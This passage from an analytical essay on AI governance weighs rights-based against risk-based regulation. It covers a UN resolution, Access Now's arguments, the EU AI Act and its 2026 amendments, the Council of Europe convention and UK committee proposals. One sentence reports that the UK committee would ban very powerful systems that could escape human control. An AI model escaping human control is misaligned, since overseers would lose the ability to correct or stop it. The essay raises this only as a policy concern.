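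The resolution's 23 operative paragraphs begin by reaffirming that international law applies to the design and use of AI. They ask states to consider human rights when writing their own rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, with allowance for national contexts and capacities. This is much looser than the Declaration's demand that states "refrain altogether" from discriminatory tools. The difference isn't surprising, since the resolution had to be acceptable to thirteen sponsors and the Council, while the Declaration needed only the agreement of its two authors.

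The resolution shows no clear sign of the Declaration's influence. The sources Shany picks out from the resolution's preamble are the two Covenants, the UN Guiding Principles, earlier Council resolutions, and other UN and UNESCO documents. Given these sources, the states did not need a campaigners' text to arrive at due diligence and remedies.

Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways". He supports a more ambitious measure, an international AI bill of human rights. The University of Oxford (2025) argued that such a bill would reduce legal uncertainty about what companies and regulators must do, and that safeguards may be too expensive or impossible to add later. Judged by that aim, the resolution is weak because Council resolutions do not bind states. The UN had barely begun to discuss anything stronger. In August 2026 Shany's institute held an informal consultation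 on possible UN standards. The Geneva Academy's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights Standard Setting at the United Nations* (2026) describes it as a small meeting to identify gaps in protection.

In a joint statement in *HRC63* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights, campaigners welcomed the resolution's content on economic and social rights and the environment. But they wanted stronger language on how AI increases harm to historically marginalised groups, and thought the resolution did too little about surveillance and the freedoms of assembly and association. Discrimination is the Declaration's own subject, and campaigners were still asking states for stronger language on it eight years after the launch.

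### Other texts with similar demands

Four days before the Council's vote, a project run by the Global Network Initiative and a research centre in Delhi published a letter in which it asked governments to base their AI rules on international human rights law, and leading AI companies to commit to the UN Guiding Principles or apply them more fully. The letter had 80 endorsers, more than twice as many as the Declaration had in 2024. *MAP-AI Open Letter*, a summary by the Association for Progressive Communications, does not mention the Declaration.

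The letter also shows that people who agree on the legal basis can disagree about which agreements or institutions to create. It favors several overlapping initiatives over a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator, while Shany wants one international bill of rights. The Declaration leaves the choice of new institutions largely open.

It is harder to tell whether the Declaration influenced the Council of Europe recommendation that Achiume praised. Access Now welcomed the experts' draft in November 2019 and filed its post under the Declaration's name. The group evidently saw a connection, but this doesn't show whether the experts did.

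The most useful sign of influence would be a change in how governments buy these systems, which paragraph 35 asks for. But in 2025 a UN working group found "significant gaps" in legislation on how states and businesses should respect human rights when they buy and deploy AI systems. In many countries, a benefits agency could therefore still buy a model without any specific legal duty to write the Declaration's safeguards into the contract.

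### What the authors did next

Amnesty International has since applied the Declaration's method to newer technology. Its *Unlawful by design* (May 2026) examines standalone generative AI systems, which produce text or images and are trained on material gathered from the web. Amnesty argues that systems built on unlawful web scraping invade privacy on a mass scale by design, enable discrimination and threaten freedom of expression and thought. It considers them "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights law and calls for their prohibition.

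Amnesty again argues from existing law, but its demand is tougher. Paragraph 48 of the Declaration rules out only particular uses of a system, whereas Amnesty now wants to prohibit a whole class of systems, mainly because of how developers obtain the data. A company therefore could not comply by improving its error rates. This shows that Amnesty, which helped write the Declaration, still finds the approach useful, but it is no evidence that anyone else has adopted it.

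According to the Declaration's homepage, it "helped put human rights arguments and framing at the center of debates" about machine learning. That is plausible for debates among campaigners and UN experts, and Achiume's report supports it, but it is doubtful for governments. In 2024 Access Now, which co-wrote the Declaration, conceded that so many new laws and proposals seemed to rest on human rights that a casual observer might think the question settled. But it warned that the effort to centre AI governance on those rights was "under threat from several angles".

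## Should AI be governed by rights or by levels of risk?

Access Now had opposed risk-based regulation since 2020, when the European Commission published a white paper proposing to sort AI systems by risk. A risk-based law sets duties according to how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A rights-based law starts from what people are entitled to and applies it to every system. Any legislature turning the Declaration's demands into binding rules has to decide how far to follow each approach.

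### Access Now's argument

Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* appeared a few months before the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The argument has four premises:

1. People's rights apply whatever the level of risk, and nobody may balance them against companies' interests.
2. Companies that assess the risks of their own products have a reason to understate them.
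3. A dangerous system that someone wrongly classes as low-risk escapes proper oversight.
4. Some uses are incompatible with human rights, so no safeguard can make them acceptable.

Access Now cites software that guesses people's gender from their faces as an example of a system that looks harmless but systematically misgenders trans and gender non-conforming people. The group counts it among the uses that no safeguard can fix, along with remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other physical features.

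Access Now proposed a mandatory human rights impact assessment for every AI application in every field, public or private. Anyone who wanted to develop or use a system would have to show that it did not violate human rights. Independent experts and regulators would carry out the assessment before launch and repeat it regularly afterwards. Access Now also joined 61 other organisations in calling for outright bans, most urgently on biometric mass surveillance.

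Access Now took the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as its model, and disagreed with the many in industry who described it as risk-based. The GDPR gives people rights over their data and imposes duties on whoever uses the data, while risk matters only in certain articles, such as those on data breaches. Access Now quoted a statement by Europe's data protection authorities that these rights hold "regardless of the level of the risks". But in the same statement, the authorities accepted risk as a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance". The GDPR is therefore a better model for keeping rights fixed while adjusting duties to risk than for treating every system alike.

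Leufer, Hidvégi (one of the Declaration's five drafters) and Zornetta later argued in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the EU's move away from the GDPR's approach weakens the protection of human rights. They also expect other countries to copy the EU, which would weaken protection there too.

### What the EU adopted

The EU went ahead with a risk-based law, the AI Act, in 2024. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

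| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools | Ban |
| High | Sorting job applications; scoring exams; credit scoring | Duties before and during use |
| Limited | Chatbots | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | No specific duties |

A model that helps a benefits agency decide whose payments to stop would normally be high-risk. Its supplier would have to manage the risks, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. The agency would have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the model. The assessment would have to set out who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they might suffer, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

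That assessment is the closest the Act comes to Access Now's remedy, but it applies to far fewer systems. It covers only high-risk uses, and is mainly required of public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants doesn't need one. The organization using the system also writes the assessment itself, whereas Access Now wanted independent experts to do it.

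The Act gives individuals some rights. Anyone can complain to a supervisory authority about a breach, and a person significantly affected by a decision can ask what part a high-risk system played in it. A person harmed by a system in a lower risk class has fewer grounds for complaint, because the Act places few duties on such systems.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI safety components in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU says compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

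Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and a ninth took effect on 2 December 2026. The ninth covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (Abreu Advogados, 2026) counts it as two bans. The EU has loosened a different requirement. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they only have to take measures to support this. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

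Some critics, including Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, think the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly allow more time.

The delay supports the Declaration's position that existing law applies even without a statute on AI. If the model wrongly flags a claimant in early 2027, she cannot rely on the Act's high-risk duties, but equality law and the GDPR still protect her.

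The amendments also help with measuring discrimination in a live system. The 2024 Act let suppliers of high-risk systems use data on ethnicity or health to detect bias. The amended law extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, and to other AI systems. The agency could therefore check its error rates by ethnicity when strictly necessary, but the amendments do not require this, so an agency that would rather not know its error rates can choose not to check.

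### Rights law weighs interests too

Access Now is right that people keep their rights even when the risk is low. Its claim that nobody may balance rights against companies' interests is harder to defend. States may lawfully limit most rights if the limit serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a European court may have to weigh a company's interests against a person's privacy.

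Access Now could reply that this weighing is different from a risk assessment. In a human rights case, the state has to justify limiting a right, and a court can reject its reasons. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no limits. A company assessing risk might accept false accusations against 100 people because the model saves money on 10,000 claims. A court applying a proportionality test would also consider whether there was a less harmful way to catch fraud.

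This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that every system needs the same checks. The right to life applies equally in a library and a mine, but safety inspectors have good reason to visit the mine more often.

### Who decides which systems are risky

Access Now plausibly claims that companies will understate their own risks, but supports this only by pointing to their incentives. Companies also know their systems better than outsiders do, and may want to find a fault before a court does. The claim counts against self-assessment more than against risk classes, because a legislature can decide which systems belong in each class.

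The EU did much of the sorting by listing high-risk uses in the Act, but it left suppliers some discretion. Under the 2024 text, a supplier can treat a listed use as not high-risk if, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so the supplier of the benefits model could not use this exception. The 2026 amendments let suppliers make another judgement. AI in a product now performs a "safety function" only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Access Now's worry is therefore still reasonable.

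### Limited staff and wrongly classified systems

Regulators cannot examine everything. In February 2026, several of them warned the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, that legal powers alone would not be enough and that they needed more money and closer cooperation (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, 2026). At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI.

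Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, 50 of which violate rights, and its regulator can examine 100 a year. If it chooses at random, it will find about five of the 50. If a rough classification puts 100 systems in the high-risk class, including 40 of the 50, the regulator can find all 40 by examining that class.

The regulator would miss the other ten, as Access Now fears. Random checks would hardly help, since ten checks among the 900 low-risk systems would have only about a one in ten chance of finding even one. Complaints are more promising because the people harmed may notice a problem that the regulator has no reason to suspect. But complaints work only if people know a system was involved and can complain whatever its risk class. A regulator with limited staff would probably do best to require disclosure and a complaints process for every system that affects people, and to reserve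 full examinations for the high-risk class.

Access Now's universal assessment would be expensive if independent experts had to do all of it. If companies did most of it, they would again have an incentive to understate risks.

### Uses that no safeguard can fix

The AI Act's bans suggest that legislators partly accept Access Now's fourth premise, and that the same technology can be intolerable in one place and permissible in another. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but generally treats it as high-risk elsewhere. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. An opponent of the exceptions could answer that the police can use them only if the cameras and software are already in place, so everyone lives with the equipment for mass surveillance.

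Even the newest ban depends partly on safeguards. A company may not market a system intended to produce non-consensual intimate images. If users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with a general image generator, the company may market it only with adequate measures to prevent this. Access Now's premise is therefore convincing for some purposes, such as undressing people without their consent, but less so for whole technologies.

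### The weaknesses of relying on rights claims

A rights-based approach has its own problems. People usually bring claims after the harm, and someone who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved may never bring one. Human rights law also binds companies mainly through national legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. The committee also thinks developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find the risks.

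These are strong objections to relying on lawsuits alone. But human rights law also requires states to prevent harm, and groups can act for people who don't know they were affected, as Global Witness did with its experiments on Facebook's job advertisements. Legislatures can make claims easier to win, too. *Written evidence (RAI0087)* (2026), a submission to the UK committee, proposes a "reverse burden of proof" to help victims of algorithmic discrimination, within an otherwise risk-based regulatory approach.

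In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha rejects several criticisms of human rights, including that rights are too individualistic and too abstract. But she argues that a human rights-based approach to AI will still fall short unless states write more specific rules and strengthen enforcement. This is probably the most useful criticism of the Declaration, which sets out many principles but has no enforcement body.

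### What a risk assessment may decide

The Declaration itself calls for risk assessment, both in investigations by states (31) and in due diligence by companies (45–48). Access Now's own complaint about incentives could also be made about the company assessments. In 2021 the group accepted that "some form of risk assessment" could follow the human rights assessment and determine its consequences.

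The dispute is over what a risk assessment may decide. In the Declaration, a high risk can add duties or stop a company from deploying a system, but a low risk never removes anyone's right to equality or a remedy. Under the AI Act, the level of risk also determines whether most of the Act's duties apply. Other laws can still protect people affected by lower-risk systems, but limiting duties by risk level becomes a serious problem if those laws are weak or if people cannot find out that a system was used.

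### Rights language and risk management

Access Now treats the GDPR as the rights-based alternative to the AI Act. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that neither law is fundamentally about rights. In their view, the EU uses the language of rights as "rhetorical cover" for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They dispute what they see as an academic consensus, represented by Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023), that European technology law is rights-driven.

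They argue partly from history, tracing the EU's concern with stability to Europe's long experience of balancing many competing states. They then compare European and American rules on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation, but do not conclude that the American approach is better. They argue that other democracies should judge European rules on evidence, without assuming that a country that declines to copy them cares less about rights.

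The text of the AI Act partly supports Mei and Sag's argument. The 2026 amendments describe its aims as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. But a legislature's motives don't determine what a law does. Under the GDPR, a benefits claimant can demand a copy of her data whatever the level of risk, and she can enforce that right even if the EU granted it to promote stability. Mei and Sag's argument seems stronger for the AI Act than for the GDPR.

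Mei and Sag acknowledge that Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, had already described the EU's AI laws as a form of risk regulation. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she cautions that lawmakers who choose to treat AI's harms as risks also import the shortcomings of risk regulation from other fields. The benefits example shows one of these shortcomings, since an agency could lower its overall error rate, and so its measured risk, without doing anything for the people it had already wrongly accused.

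### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The treaty combines the two approaches more evenly than the AI Act does. It requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and provide remedies. They must also manage risks, with measures that depend on how severe and probable the harm is, and consider whether some uses need a ban.

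The convention is weaker on companies. It binds public authorities and private actors working for them, but lets each state choose whether to apply the same obligations to other private actors or address their risks in other ways. A bank that used the benefits model to screen borrowers might therefore face different rules in different countries.

The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, still listed no date of entry into force in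 mid-2026.

Ratification may change little inside the EU. Under the draft decision published by EU Monitor, the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. It would therefore apply a treaty based on human rights largely through a law organised by levels of risk.

### The UK committee's combination

The UK has signed the convention but not ratified it, and has no general statute on AI. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one that would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the others in a "principled and risk-based way".

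The bans rest on the same idea as Access Now's. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) describes some uses of AI as "incompatible with human rights" and suggests subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling as candidates for a ban. A public consultation would settle the details. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee would also prohibit very powerful systems that could escape human control, a proposal well beyond the Declaration's subject.

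For everything else, duties would increase with the risk. Tools for shopping or planning social events would face light requirements, while high-risk systems would need prior approval. Requiring prior approval is stricter than the AI Act, under which most suppliers of listed high-risk systems check their own compliance. It would also partly address Access Now's objection to self-assessment. Organisations would have to disclose their use of any system with significant effects on people, and a single regulator would receive concerns and penalise wrongdoing.

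The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when ten campaigners and experts published the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The letter calls for a "human rights-based AI Bill", yet the report it praises as "a clear blueprint" recommends a risk-based approach. The signatories evidently accept much risk classification as long as it comes with bans, binding duties and an independent regulator. They also oppose any exemption that would reduce the protection of rights, but do not say whether lighter duties for low-risk systems would count as one.
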